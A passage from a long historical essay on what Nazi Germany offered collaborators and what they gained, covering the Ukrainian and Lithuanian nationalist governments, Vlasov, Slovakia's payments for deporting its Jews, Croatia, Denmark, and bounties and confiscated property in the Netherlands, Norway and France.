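The OUN-B's militia took a leading part in violence against Jews. Before retreating, the Soviet secret police had murdered thousands of prisoners in the city. The Germans made Jews carry out the corpses, and many local people blamed the Jews for the murders. On 1 July militiamen took Jews from their homes and the streets to three prisons, where crowds and militiamen beat them and Germans shot many. From 2 July the militia worked under the SS, arresting Jews for mass shootings.

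According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the pogrom alone killed at least several hundred people and possibly a few thousand. For the pogrom and the shootings together, Himka compares the Jewish council's estimate of 2,000 missing with a German report of 7,000 shot. He suspects that the first figure is too low and the second perhaps too high.

The OUN-B had prepared for violence before the invasion. Its instructions of May 1941 allowed the militia to "liquidate undesirable Polish, Russian, and Jewish activists". On the day of the proclamation, the OUN-B put up posters that named Jews among the enemies to destroy, according to EHRI, a European network for Holocaust research.

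Himka argues that the OUN-B militia joined the pogrom largely to win German favour, in the hope that Germany would recognise the state, though Germany had never agreed to do so. In his view the movement's antisemitism made it easier to take part but did not by itself cause the pogrom. Rossoliński-Liebe puts more weight on ideology and treats mass violence as central to the OUN's beliefs. An autobiography that Stetsko wrote for the Germans that July supports both views, since he was trying to impress his captors and he endorsed "bringing German methods of exterminating Jewry to Ukraine". The historian Taras Hunczak has questioned whether the document is authentic, but Himka finds his case unconvincing.

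### The Lithuanian provisional government

In Lithuania the LAF rose against the retreating Soviets, who had deported thousands of people a week earlier. On 23 June it announced on Kaunas radio that the country was independent again and had a government. Škirpa was to lead the government, but the Germans would not let him leave Berlin, so Juozas Ambrazevičius, a professor of philology, took his place. Kasparavičius (2017), in *Lithuanian Political Illusions*, notes that neither the German army in Kaunas nor the authorities in Berlin ever opened official relations with the new government. No other country recognised it either. The United States had immediately said that the German invasion would not bring the Baltic nations freedom.

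This government was better staffed than Stetsko's, because many officials from before the Soviet occupation returned to their posts. The Germans disarmed the rebels within days but did not arrest the ministers. In late July a German civil administration began to take over the country. Left with nothing to govern, the cabinet dissolved itself on 5 August, still insisting on its friendship with Germany. Most members refused to join the council that the Germans then set up under General Petras Kubiliūnas. After the LAF complained to Hitler in a memorandum in September, the Germans banned the organization and sent its leader in Lithuania, Leonas Prapuolenis, to Dachau.

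The government also encouraged the persecution of Jews. Kasparavičius shows from its minutes that on 25 June it resolved to expand partisan operations in places where "gangs of Bolsheviks, Communists and Jews" remained. The next day it asked the German commandant to let its partisans operate more widely. On 27 June a minister told the cabinet he had seen a group of men torture Jews to death at a garage in Kaunas. *The Burden of 1941* (Sužiedėlis, 2001) reports that the cabinet decided partisans and individuals should avoid executing Jews in public, but that measures against the Jews were still necessary. On 1 August the government drafted a statute modelled on German antisemitic law.

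Sužiedėlis finds no plan by the government to kill the Jews as a whole, but it had approved forming the Lithuanian companies that the Germans soon used for mass shootings in the forts around Kaunas. Between June and December 1941, German and Lithuanian units murdered more than 120,000 people in Lithuania, most of them Jews. Sužiedėlis thinks no Lithuanian leader could have prevented the murders, but that public opposition might have dissuaded some of the men who took part.

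### Self-administrations, land and the Belarusian council

Germany gave the Baltic countries some administration of their own. Kubiliūnas headed a group of "general counsellors" in Lithuania, General Oskars Dankers led the Latvian self-administration, and Hjalmar Mäe led the Estonian one. They dealt with matters such as schools, local government and welfare. A German commissioner in each country could overrule and dismiss them, and they had to help Germany find workers and recruits. The part of Ukraine governed by Koch had even less autonomy.

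The Soviet authorities had nationalised land, factories and houses in the Baltic countries in 1940. The former owners expected to get their property back, but Germany treated it as its own booty.

In Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, most peasants wanted an end to the collective farms. The Germans kept them, largely because it was easier to collect grain from a few big farms than from many small ones. In February 1942 Rosenberg announced a "new agrarian order", which renamed the collectives communal farms, allowed larger private plots and promised a gradual return to individual farming. By the usual accounts, only a small minority of farms had changed in more than name by the time the Germans retreated.

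Belarusian nationalists were weaker than their Ukrainian or Lithuanian counterparts and got less at first, mainly a welfare organisation. In December 1943 the SS general Curt von Gottberg, who ran the German administration in Minsk, allowed the creation of a Belarusian Central Council under Radaslau Astrouski. Its main task was to help raise a home guard against Soviet partisans, and in the spring of 1944 it called up more than 20,000 men. On 27 June 1944, six days before Soviet troops took Minsk, about a thousand delegates met there for a congress that declared the council the country's only legitimate representative.

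### What Germany offered once it was losing

| Date | Concession | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| February 1943 | Former owners in the Baltic countries may reclaim nationalised property | 17 months until the Red Army took Vilnius, 20 until it took Riga |
| June 1943 | Peasants in the occupied Soviet territories may own their land | Five months until it took Kyiv |
| December 1943 | Belarusian Central Council | Six months until it took Minsk |
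| November 1944 | Committee and army for General Vlasov | Six months until Germany surrendered |
| March 1945 | Recognition of a Ukrainian National Committee | Two months until Germany surrendered |

The Baltic countries came closest to a real negotiation. In late 1942 Alfreds Valdmanis, a member of the Latvian self-administration, proposed that Germany give Latvia the same kind of independence that Slovakia had in return for an army of 100,000 men. During 1943 Rosenberg's ministry and Himmler, who wanted soldiers for the SS, both came to support some autonomy for Latvia and Estonia, but Hitler refused. The SS recruited Latvians and Estonians anyway, increasingly by conscription, and put their divisions under German command.

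Lithuanians mostly refused to join an SS legion in the spring of 1943. In reprisal, the Germans closed the universities and sent 46 prominent Lithuanians to Stutthof concentration camp. In February 1944 the Germans offered better terms, agreeing that General Povilas Plechavičius could raise a force under Lithuanian officers that would serve only in Lithuania. Far more men volunteered than the Germans had expected. Within three months the SS demanded control of the force and an oath to Hitler. When Plechavičius resisted, the Germans arrested him and his staff, shot dozens of his men and sent several thousand others to Germany. This was one of the few cases in the east where Germany broke a specific agreement.

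### Vlasov

Andrei Vlasov was a Soviet general who had helped defend Moscow. The Germans captured him in July 1942, and he offered to work against Stalin. German propaganda officers had him sign an appeal from a fictitious "Russian Committee" in Smolensk. It promised Russians an end to the collective farms and an honourable peace. German aircraft dropped the appeal as leaflets over the Soviet lines in early 1943, but some fell on the German side, where Russians began to ask about the committee.

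In the spring of 1943 the German army sent Vlasov on speaking tours behind the front. He talked about Germany as an equal partner, and Keitel had him confined to the Berlin area. On 8 June Hitler told his generals that he would never build a Russian army. They could use Vlasov's name to encourage desertion, as long as nobody took the promises seriously.

The army had been ignoring the "iron principle" since 1941 because it was short of men. By the usual estimates, at least 800,000 Soviet citizens served in the German forces during the war, many of them prisoners trying to escape starvation. Hitler tolerated this as long as they served in small units under German officers and had no political leadership of their own.

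Himmler received Vlasov on 16 September 1944, after the Red Army had reached Poland. He let Vlasov form a Committee for the Liberation of the Peoples of Russia, which published its programme in Prague on 14 November. Himmler initially authorised two divisions, but only one was ready to fight before the war ended. It attacked briefly on the Oder in April 1945, marched to Bohemia against German orders, and in May helped the Czech rising against the SS in Prague. The Soviet authorities hanged Vlasov in 1946.

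### Would earlier concessions have won support?

Wilfried Strik-Strikfeldt, a German officer who worked with Vlasov, argued in his memoir, *Against Stalin and Hitler*, that Russians would have joined Germany in large numbers if it had treated them as allies. He was not a neutral witness, since he had spent two years trying to persuade his superiors of this. But the historian Alexander Dallin, in *German Rule in Russia* (1957), also found widespread discontent with Soviet rule in 1941, and showed how Germany failed to exploit it because of its brutality and its decision to keep the collective farms.

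Other historians doubt that German promises to nationalists would have achieved much. *Harvest of Despair* (2004), Karel Berkhoff's study of Koch's Ukraine, describes a largely rural population that cared more about land and food than about a national state. Activists who came from Galicia often got little response. The nationalities also wanted incompatible things. Most Ukrainian leaders refused to join Vlasov's committee because a Russian led it, and a German promise of Ukrainian independence would have alienated many Russians.

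Gerhard Weinberg rejects the question, arguing that Germany had invaded to take the land and that a German government willing to give it back would have had little reason to invade. In Ukraine, according to EHRI, the occupiers starved people in Kyiv and Kharkiv and deported one and a half million non-Jews as forced labourers. Germany had also let some two million Soviet prisoners of war die by the spring of 1942. A political declaration would have had to outweigh this treatment.

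Lithuania is the best evidence that the terms Germany offered affected how much support it received. Few Lithuanians joined the SS legion of 1943, but many volunteered a year later for a force with Lithuanian officers. Fear of the approaching Red Army may explain part of the difference. But Lithuania already had a working administration in 1941, and its people had risen against the Soviets, so Germany could probably have won considerable support there by leaving the provisional government in place. In Ukraine and Russia, abolishing the collective farms would probably have won more support than recognising Stetsko or Vlasov, but Göring wanted the farms kept so that Germany could take their grain.

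## What was independence worth in Slovakia and Croatia?

Independence gave the Slovak and Croatian governments a great deal of power over their own inhabitants but little against Germany. Both had an army, a police force, a currency and diplomats. Germany still replaced Slovak ministers it disliked and let Italy take much of the Croatian coast. But when the Slovak government stopped deporting Jews in October 1942 and refused to resume in 1943, Germany did not punish it.

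### Independence or partition

Slovakia had been part of Czechoslovakia since 1918. It gained self-government after the Munich agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Czechoslovak border regions. Jozef Tiso, a Catholic priest, became its premier. In November Germany and Italy awarded Slovakia's fertile south to Hungary. About 860,000 people lived there, most of them Hungarians.

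That winter two of Tiso's more radical colleagues, Ferdinand Ďurčanský and Alexander Mach, visited Göring. According to the Nuremberg prosecution, in a transcript on PHDN, they wanted independence with strong political, economic and military ties to Germany. Ďurčanský had told Göring in October that Slovakia would deal with its Jews much as Germany did.

Germany had not yet decided that there should be a Slovak state. Tönsmeyer's *Die Bedeutung der Slowakei für das Deutsche Reich in den Jahren 1939-1945* lists the alternatives. Leaders of the German minority wanted the Reich to annex at least the west of the country, and the German General Staff preferred to leave Slovakia with the Czechs. Hitler had earlier meant to give it to Hungary as a reward for helping to destroy Czechoslovakia.

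On the night of 9 March 1939, the government in Prague sent gendarmes and troops to take control of Slovakia, and dismissed Tiso. Hitler received Tiso in Berlin on 13 March and offered to support an independent Slovakia. Otherwise, he said, he would leave the country to its fate, which meant partition, with Hungary taking much of it. The Slovak parliament declared independence the next day, and German troops occupied Prague on 15 March.

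### The protection treaty

Germany and Slovakia completed a treaty on 23 March. In the text on PHDN, Germany "undertakes to protect the political independence of the State of Slovakia" and the integrity of its territory. This was a promise in the strict sense, and firmer than the one France got in the armistice. The treaty was to run for 25 years, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Treaty Terms* (1939).

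In return, Germany could build and garrison military installations in a strip of western Slovakia. Slovakia also agreed to organise its army and conduct its foreign policy in close cooperation with Germany. Early press reports had made the terms sound more favourable to Slovakia. *Slovak-German Pact Signed* (Papers Past, 20 March) reported that German troops would leave as soon as the Czech soldiers had gone. In the Evening Post's *German Protection* (1939), Tiso insisted that his country was under German protection but not a protectorate. Slovakia's Nation's Memory Institute (ÚPN) takes the opposite view, that the treaty subordinated the new state's foreign policy, army and economy to German interests.

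Hungary attacked eastern Slovakia on the day Germany signed the guarantee. Germany did not defend its new client, and Slovakia had to give up a strip of land. Tönsmeyer points out that Germany had reserved the right to decide what to do if Poland or Hungary attacked. The two countries were Slovakia's only neighbours apart from Germany and the German-occupied Czech lands, so the guarantee did not oblige Germany to help against any likely invader.

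A confidential economic protocol accompanied the treaty. It gave Germany first claim on any natural resources that Slovakia did not need. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the German foreign minister, would not have signed the treaty without the protocol.

Slovakia became more secure in September 1939, when its troops joined the invasion of Poland. Germany let it take back border districts that Poland had acquired since 1920. In October Hitler told the Slovak envoy that Slovakia's conduct had finally established it as a state, which suggests that the treaty had not been enough to do so.

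### Salzburg, July 1940

During its first year, the new Slovak state was useful to Germany as a *Visitenkarte*, or calling card. Germany depended on food from the Danube countries and wanted to show their governments that they could accept its protection without losing their sovereignty. It therefore did not try to impose Nazi ideas on Slovakia and kept its influence discreet. It paid Franz Karmasin, the leader of the German minority, who promised Ribbentrop that he would keep Germany's intention to exercise influence secret, according to a memorandum in Harvard Law School Library's *Translation of Document 2794-PS*.

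After defeating France, Germany had less reason to be careful. On 25 June 1940 its envoy in Bratislava, Hans Bernard, wrote that Germany could now stop using Slovakia as a calling card and make clear that only German wishes counted there. Ďurčanský, by then both foreign and interior minister, had annoyed Berlin by acting too independently.

German officials disagreed about what to do. The Nazi Party leadership wanted to bring Slovakia closer to the status of the Czech Protectorate, and business circles wanted a customs and currency union. The Foreign Office prevailed with its recommendation to change only the ministers. It did not want to alarm the other governments of the region or lose its own responsibility for Slovakia to a rival.

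On 28 July Ribbentrop met Tiso in Salzburg and demanded a new government. The Germans accused the Slovaks of breaking the protection treaty and used their guarantee of Slovak independence to justify interfering, arguing that Germany could not tolerate internal decay that endangered that independence. Tiso gave in. Vojtech Tuka, the strongly pro-German prime minister, also took over foreign affairs, and Mach became interior minister. Germany sent advisers into almost every area of public life, and Tuka asked for Ribbentrop's approval even on trivial matters.

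Tiso nevertheless remained president and leader of the only Slovak party. By 1942 he had pushed Tuka aside. Germany did not intervene to save Tuka, although he was the more obedient partner, apparently because it preferred the man who could keep the country calm.

### Deliveries on credit

Germany gained control of much of the Slovak economy without having to administer the country. Nižňanský and Tulkisová (2006), in *Preparing and Signing of the Slovak-German Agreement on Defence Economy*, show that the Slovak side dragged out talks on the arms industry. But in January 1940 it signed an agreement that let Germany control production in the 25 most important armaments firms. The German share of capital in Slovak companies rose from 4 per cent in 1938 to 51.6 per cent in 1942, partly because German banks had taken over the Czech banks that owned them.

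As in France, Germany paid for many of its imports from Slovakia with credits in a clearing account. An agreement of August 1940 required each side to make payments promptly whatever the account's balance, so Germany could owe any amount. Its debt to Slovakia, on which it paid no interest, rose from 86 million Reichsmarks in 1940 to 275.7 million in 1942. By July 1944 it had reached about 574 million, twice the Slovak state's annual spending.

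Tönsmeyer cites figures for what Germany owed per inhabitant of each partner country:

| Country | Clearing debt per inhabitant (Reichsmarks) |
|---|---|
| Slovakia | 193 |
| Hungary | 71 |
| Romania | 52 |
| Bulgaria | 12 |

The most dependent of the four allies extended the most credit to Germany. Slovakia's boom in 1942 and 1943 came from running existing factories at full capacity for the German war effort.

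Slovakia also sent two divisions to the Soviet Union because its leaders hoped to earn back the land they had lost to Hungary in 1938. Hungary was fighting on the same side, and Germany never gave the land back. The Slovak divisions had the highest desertion rate of any troops on the German side, and in October 1943 almost 3,000 men went over to the Soviets together.

### Five hundred Reichsmarks a person

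In February 1942 the German Foreign Office asked Slovakia for 20,000 young, strong Jews to work in the east. By then the Slovak government had barred Jews from many occupations and had closed or confiscated their businesses. According to its interior ministry, this had left 16,000 households unable to support themselves, and the state did not want to pay for them. German officials reported that the Slovak government accepted the request eagerly. The first train of deportees left on 25 March.

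It is less clear who proposed deporting whole families. Dieter Wisliceny, the German adviser on Jewish affairs in Bratislava, testified after the war that Tuka had asked for it and that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations for the SS, at first refused. Wisliceny had good reason to shift the blame. But no evidence has emerged that Germany pressured Slovakia at this stage, and the new German envoy, Hanns Ludin, reported in April that Slovakia had agreed without pressure.

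Germany then charged Slovakia for taking the Jews. In a note of 29 April, translated in Jewish Virtual Library's *Expenses for Food, Clothing, and Housing for Jews from Slovakia*, the German legation requested 500 Reichsmarks for each person. It said the money would cover lodging, food, clothing and "vocational retraining", and complained that few of the deportees were able-bodied. In June the Slovak government agreed to pay. Germany gave up any claim to the property the deportees had left in Slovakia.

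According to the Auschwitz Museum's *Deportations of Jews from Slovakia*, the fees for deporting Slovakia's Jews almost equalled what the state expected to gain from confiscating their property. If so, the government was not deporting people mainly for profit. The museum calls Slovakia the only state to pay substantial sums for deporting its Jews. Croatia agreed that October to pay a smaller fee of 30 Reichsmarks a person.

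Hlavinka (2022) counts around 57,700 people deported by 20 October 1942, about 39,000 of them to the Lublin area and 18,700 to Auschwitz. Only a few hundred survived. The fee for all of them would have been about 29 million Reichsmarks, roughly a tenth of what Germany owed Slovakia on the clearing account that year.

Germany also gave assurances about the deportees, which were lies. On 10 April one of Himmler's representatives, usually identified as Reinhard Heydrich, told Tuka that families would stay together permanently near Lublin and that baptised Jews would have their own settlement. Slovak soldiers returning from the east soon described what was happening to Jews there, which helped turn opinion at home against the deportations.

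### Stopping the trains

A train due to leave on 24 June did not leave. About 35,000 Jews had papers exempting them from deportation, many because the economy needed them. Ludin told Berlin that the deportations were very unpopular, but that Tuka wanted to continue them and had asked for sharp diplomatic pressure on his own government.

Berlin's response was mild. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the senior official at the Foreign Office, told Ludin that he could occasionally mention to Tiso that stopping the deportations would cause surprise in Germany. Seven more trains left, the last on 20 October. In 1943 Germany tried several times to restart the deportations. The Slovak government refused, and Germany took no action against it.

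This looks like strong evidence that Slovakia had some real freedom. Tönsmeyer is more sceptical because she thinks Slovakia had largely done what Germany wanted by then. She also notes that the halt coincided with Himmler's plan to sell exit permits to rich Jews. But the attempts of 1943 show that Germany still wanted the remaining Jews deported.

Romania's example supports the view that a satellite could refuse to deport Jews. Its government had murdered hundreds of thousands of Jews in the territories it took from the Soviet Union, and in the summer of 1942 it agreed to deport others to German-occupied Poland. It then backed out, and Germany did not demand the removal of the ministers responsible. The Slovak government could therefore probably also have refused in March 1942 and withstood the consequences.

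### The uprising of 1944

On 29 August 1944 partisans and part of the Slovak army rose against Tiso and his German allies. German troops entered the country and defeated the rebels within two months. Tiso accepted the occupation and remained president, but the SS now controlled security. It hunted down the remaining Jews with help from Slovak units and deported more than 12,000 of them.

The treaty still had almost twenty years to run. According to Tönsmeyer, some in the SS planned, after a German victory, to Germanise part of the Slovak population, deport or kill the rest, and settle Germans on the land. Ludin and his closest staff had a milder plan that would have left the Slovaks little more than cultural autonomy.

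### A state for the Ustaša

When Germany invaded Yugoslavia in April 1941, its agents first approached Vladko Maček, whose Peasant Party represented most Croats. Germany turned to the Ustaša only after he refused to lead a state under German protection. On 10 April, as German troops entered Zagreb, the Ustaša officer Slavko Kvaternik proclaimed independence with the help of Edmund Veesenmayer, the German Foreign Office's envoy. Ante Pavelić, the movement's leader, arrived from exile in Italy a few days later.

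Pavelić received all of Bosnia and Herzegovina, which roughly doubled the size of his state. In treaties signed in Rome on 18 May, he gave Italy much of Dalmatia, including Split, in return for its support. Croatia also accepted limits on its troops near the coast and agreed not to keep a navy in the Adriatic. The crown went to an Italian duke, who never came to Croatia. Hitler had left the Adriatic to Mussolini and would not quarrel with him over a client, just as he would not offend Vichy for the Bretons.

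The German and Italian armies divided Croatia between them, with the Germans in the north-east and the Italians in the south-west. Croatia had to help pay for both armies and printed money to do so. Germany's two chief representatives in Zagreb gave Hitler opposite advice. The envoy, Siegfried Kasche, defended Pavelić, while the army's plenipotentiary, General Edmund Glaise von Horstenau, reported on the regime's crimes and incompetence.

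When Italy surrendered in September 1943, Pavelić cancelled the Rome treaties with Hitler's approval and claimed Dalmatia. But German troops took the main ports, and communist partisans held much of the countryside, so he gained little more than a legal title.

### What the Ustaša did with its power

About 30 per cent of the new state's 6.5 million inhabitants were Orthodox Serbs. The Ustaša set out to get rid of them by murder, expulsion and forced conversion to Catholicism. By the usual estimates, it killed more than 300,000 Serbs. Some 30,000 Jews and at least 25,000 Roma from Croatia and Bosnia also died. The Ustaša ran its own camps, the largest at Jasenovac, and murdered most of these people itself. It handed several thousand Jews to Germany in 1942 and 1943.

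Pavelić's regime began massacring Serbs within weeks of taking power. It had its own laws, militia and police, and did not need German orders. Hitler encouraged it, telling Pavelić in June 1941 that a stable Croatia would need fifty years of national intolerance. Many German officers objected, mainly because the massacres were driving Serbs into the resistance. By late 1942 Glaise von Horstenau and others wanted Pavelić removed, but Hitler kept him. Removing him would have meant finding another Croatian partner or governing the country directly, and Germany was short of troops.

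| | Slovakia | Croatia |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Its own, organised in cooperation with Germany; German bases in the west | Its own regular army and Ustaša militia; other Croats served in German-led divisions |
| Police | Its own, with German advisers from 1940; under SS control from autumn 1944 | Its own, including the camps; Himmler had a separate police representative from 1943 |
| Currency | The koruna; exchange rate fixed in 1939 and never adjusted for inflation | The kuna; heavy inflation |
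| Diplomacy | Its own legations, but foreign policy tied to Germany | Its own legations, mostly in Axis countries |
| Borders | Lost land to Hungary in 1938 and 1939; gained some from Poland | Gained Bosnia; lost much of Dalmatia to Italy until 1943 |
| Ministers | Germany dictated the changes of 1940; Tiso stayed | Pavelić chose them, sometimes under German pressure |

### Denmark

Denmark kept more of its independence than Slovakia or Croatia for three years, although it gave Germany less. Germany invaded on 9 April 1940 but assured the Danish government in writing that it did not intend to infringe the country's territorial integrity or political independence. The government protested but within hours ordered its forces to stop fighting. Denmark kept its King, parliament, courts, police and a small army, and Germany dealt with it through the German Foreign Office.

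The Danes made serious concessions. They interned communists in 1941, in breach of their constitution, and joined the Anti-Comintern Pact. But they refused to introduce anti-Jewish laws, and until the autumn of 1943 Germany did not force them to. In March 1943 they held a free parliamentary election, in which the Danish Nazis won about 2 per cent of the vote. Werner Best, the SS lawyer who had recommended Breton independence, was by then Germany's representative in Copenhagen. He presented the country to Berlin as a success because a handful of German officials could supervise it and its farms sent Germany large amounts of butter and meat.

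The arrangement collapsed that August, after a wave of strikes and sabotage. Germany demanded that the government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused on 28 August and stopped governing. The next day the German army declared martial law and disarmed Danish forces, while the Danish navy sank many of its own ships. Senior civil servants kept running the ministries. When Germany tried to deport the Jews in October, more than 7,000 escaped to Sweden, most of them with help from other Danes.

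### What the better-treated governments had in common

Denmark and Slovakia both kept order with little German effort and sent Germany things it needed. Germany had no immediate plan to annex or settle either country, although it had longer-term ambitions in both. In Ukraine and the Baltic countries it wanted the land itself, so local governments were obstacles. Norway and the Netherlands had useful economies too, but no established government had stayed to cooperate.

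Croatia fits this pattern less well. It supplied Germany with bauxite, timber and workers, and Germany did not want to settle it during the war. But it was one of the most violent places in occupied Europe, and German troops had to fight there until 1945. Evidently, a client ruler could fail to keep order and still stay in power if Germany had nobody better to replace him.

The Slovak government's defenders have argued that it had to cooperate to preserve the state. That may be true of the arms factories and perhaps of the troops, but it is a weak defence of the deportations, because Denmark refused even to pass anti-Jewish laws and still had a working parliament in the summer of 1943.

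## What did individual collaborators gain, and what did it cost them?

Many individual collaborators got what they wanted, at least for a while. Germany put off peace treaties and independence until after the war, but it could hand out wages, jobs, bounties and other people's property at once. The main exception was land in the East, which Germany could deliver only by winning the war. Germany seldom paid for these rewards itself, because much of what it gave came from dispossessed Jews or from the occupied countries' own treasuries.

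From 1944, many people who had taken these rewards lost their freedom, civil rights or lives. How severely they suffered depended greatly on the country and on luck.

### Soldiers' pay and widows' pensions

The Légion des volontaires français (LVF), which the Paris parties founded in July 1941 to fight in the Soviet Union, paid well. Barbier's master's thesis on Frenchmen who died in German uniform, *Les volontaires français décédés sous l'uniforme allemand* (2023), gives a married private's pay as 5,400 francs. This was probably a monthly sum, which would have been more than most French workers earned.

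Barbier also examined 304 applications for German pensions. Families of dead volunteers had made 39 of them, and 29 of these families received money from the military pensions office for Berlin and Brandenburg. The amount depended mainly on the man's rank and the number of his children:

| Rank of the dead man | Recipient | Total in Reichsmarks | In francs, at 20 to the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Widow, no children | 660 | 13,200 |
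| Private | Widow, three children | 1,222 | 24,440 |
| Senior sergeant | Widow, one child | 1,050 | 21,000 |
| Warrant officer | Widow, three children | 3,187 | 63,740 |
| Major | Widow, one child | 3,987 | 79,740 |

The private's childless widow therefore got about two and a half months of her husband's pay. The office turned down two women who had no marriage certificate and the family of a man whom a sentry shot as he tried to escape. Volunteers who applied for themselves, most of them wounded, did worse than the bereaved families, and only 100 of 265 succeeded. These numbers are small, but they suggest that Germany paid men more reliably when they could still fight.

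Barbier cites an estimate that about one in three Frenchmen who fought for Germany died, including members of the Milice. The totals behind this estimate are uncertain. Barbier puts the LVF at 10,000 men, while Chemins de mémoire's *The files of the LVF and the Légion tricolore* says that about 6,000 fought in it. If the estimate is even roughly right, a volunteer was far more likely to die at the front than to be executed by a postwar court.

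Some men enlisted to get out of captivity. A French archive inventory on the EHRI website has one heading for prisoners of war freed as volunteers for the LVF and another for men freed to work in the eastern war zone or to join an Arab legion, but neither heading includes numbers. By the usual accounts, joining the Milice also exempted a young man from the STO, the compulsory labour service. Germany gave up very little in these exchanges, because it gained a soldier or a policeman for each prisoner or labourer it lost.

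### Jobs for party members

Party membership became much more attractive once it could lead to a job. According to Eriksen's *Opptalt og solgt*, NS had about 2,700 members before the war and more than 25,000 by the end of 1940, three months after Terboven made it Norway's only legal party. In the Netherlands, the NSB had more than 90,000 members by the summer of 1941, about three times as many as before the invasion.

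Membership figures alone do not show why the newcomers joined or whether most were careerists. Early Dutch historians described NSB members as opportunists and resentful failures, but von Frijtag Drabbe Künzel (2015), in *National concerns and international collaboration*, cites newer research that finds a good deal of conviction among them. Many people also joined because they thought Germany had won.

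Kaare Stang, a Norwegian lawyer, had both motives. He joined NS when it was founded in 1933, years before membership could benefit him. On 1 January 1941 he became price inspector for the county of Vestfold, south of Oslo, and late in 1942 the regime put him in charge of winding up the property of every Jewish family there. He wrote to his mother that removing the Jews had been a hard but necessary operation.

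### Jewish property in Norway

Quisling's law of October 1942 confiscated everything Norway's Jews owned, including 401 businesses. A Liquidation Board under the finance minister appointed 63 administrators to sell it, among them 24 lawyers, six rural police chiefs and a bookseller. Some people the board approached refused, usually saying they were too busy. The historian Stine Eriksen Mangset, cited by Eriksen, found no evidence that anyone suffered for refusing.

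In Tønsberg, officials valued the stock of Isak Plesansky's clothes shop at 44,664 kroner. The nearby internment camp at Berg, which was holding the county's Jewish men, took many of the clothes, as well as a safe, four bicycles, three armchairs and a sewing machine. Within three weeks of the administrators' first meeting, someone else had taken over the lease on the family's flat. By then Plesansky, his wife and their two younger children had died in Auschwitz. The wife of a guard at Berg bought a teddy bear belonging to another family, the Lahns of Sandefjord, for four kroner.

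The proceeds were supposed to go to the Norwegian treasury, but Germany took a share first. Under an agreement with Quisling's regime, it received the gold, silver and jewellery as a contribution to the war effort, and the German army got the watches. The Norwegian government's *Inndragning av jødisk eiendom i Norge under den 2. verdenskrig* (1997), an official committee's report, includes a minority statement by two members, who found that Nazis and Nazi organisations had stolen or been given many of the remaining assets. By the end of the war the Liquidation Board had also spent about 30 per cent of the pooled proceeds from the victims' property on its own administration.

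In France, Vichy similarly put tens of thousands of Jewish businesses under temporary administrators, who drew their fees from the businesses they were selling or closing.

### Bounties in the Netherlands

In early 1943 the German police believed that about 25,000 Jews were in hiding in the Netherlands. Hanns Rauter, the head of the SS and police there, proposed to Himmler that the police pay rewards for arrests. Wilhelm Harster, who commanded the security police, set the reward at 7.50 guilders a person, according to TracesOfWar's *Column Henneicke*. He allowed double in some cases, such as when the person had also broken regulations, and there was a separate budget for informants. Joods Monument's *Kopgeld* notes that private individuals could also claim the reward.

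The most notorious bounty hunters were the Henneicke Column, named after its leader, Wim Henneicke, a former car mechanic. EHRI's *Kolonne Henneicke* says the group was part of the office that cleared the homes of deported Jews, and was active between March and September 1943. The Los Angeles Times' *Nazis Paid Bounty Hunters to Turn In Jews, Book Says* summarises research by the Dutch journalist Ad van Liempt, who went through 450,000 prosecution files. He found 54 men, many of them previously unemployed or poorly paid, who caught between 8,000 and 9,000 people. They tricked victims by posing as friends or relatives, and knocked out one man's teeth to make him say where his children were. Van Liempt concludes that they acted out of greed and hatred of Jews, and knew that the people they caught would probably be killed.

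The men earned about 15 guilders a week plus the premium. If the Germans paid it for every arrest, each man received an average of 1,100 to 1,250 guilders in premiums over about seven months, more than twice his wages for the same period. According to the usual accounts, the money came from confiscated Jewish assets.

The Times of Israel's *Dutch bounty hunters preyed on Jews during Holocaust, study shows* gives other figures for the bounty, citing Pinchas Bar Efrat's finding that it began at five guilders and reached 40 towards the end of the war. The article equates five guilders with a week's pay for an unskilled worker, which is hard to reconcile with the column's basic wage of 15.

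Van Liempt told Israel National News that he knew of no other country where Germany paid such premiums. But the SS officer Alois Brunner is generally thought to have paid informers for turning in Jews in Nice in the autumn of 1943.

Some informers gained their own safety. The German police arrested Ans van Dijk, a Jewish woman, in Amsterdam in 1943, and she agreed to work for them to avoid deportation. By the usual accounts she betrayed more than a hundred people in hiding. The Germans did not deport her, but the Dutch executed her in 1948.

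### The gang in the rue Lauriston

In Paris the largest rewards went to criminals. Henri Lafont, who had a long police record, began in 1940 by buying black-market goods for German military intelligence. He got the Germans to release convicts to work for him and later took on Pierre Bonny, a former police inspector convicted of corruption. Their gang, based at 93 rue Lauriston, hunted the Resistance for the German security police, tortured prisoners, and robbed Jews and wealthy Parisians. Its members carried German police passes, so the French police could not arrest them.

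Nobody has a reliable figure for the profits of Lafont's gang. Germany could be generous with buyers like him because it was spending the francs that France paid in occupation costs. The goods went to Germany, and French taxpayers covered both the purchase price and the middleman's cut.

Lafont and Bonny's impunity ended with the occupation. They hid on a farm after the Germans left Paris, and a French firing squad shot them both in late December 1944.

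### Farms in the East

Dutch farmers were short of land, and in July 1941 three senior Dutch agricultural officials, none of them a member of the NSB, agreed to recruit about 3,000 men to run farms in Ukraine. The Netherlands was to get a share of the harvest in return. A Dutch official who helped organise the scheme said it was "highly probable" that the men could later settle there permanently, but Germany had not signed anything about land.

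In September, Berlin told Cees Staf, who ran the recruitment, that Ukraine was closed because it was still a military zone, but he should keep recruiting. The first 200 or so men left in November and got as far as Łódź, in annexed Poland, where nobody was ready for them. They spent the winter in barracks. In spring the Germans scattered them across White Ruthenia, a poor part of Belarus full of Soviet partisans. Within a year partisans had killed more than twenty of the Dutchmen, and a few months later the number had doubled. Fewer than 400 had gone, because many applicants changed their minds.

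The NSB took over the scheme in June 1942. Rost van Tonningen founded the Nederlandsche Oost Compagnie (NOC), whose name recalled the old Dutch East India Company, and agreed four conditions with Rosenberg's ministry. The company would be Germany's only partner for Dutch labour in the East, all workers would be volunteers, Germans and Dutchmen would have equal status, and Dutch supervisors would oversee the Dutch. Rost van Tonningen's real aim was to obtain land for exclusively Dutch settlements.

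About 5,500 Dutch people went east. Most were NSB members, and the jobs paid well. Some craftsmen and shopkeepers were there to replace murdered Jews. EHNE's *The Dutch colonization project during World War Two* shows that the Dutch state invested millions in the project, but that local German officials saw the Dutch presence as a favour from Germany. A *Haaretz* article excerpted in History News Network's *'White Jews', not 'good Nazis'* reports that Germans despised the settlers and called them "white Jews".

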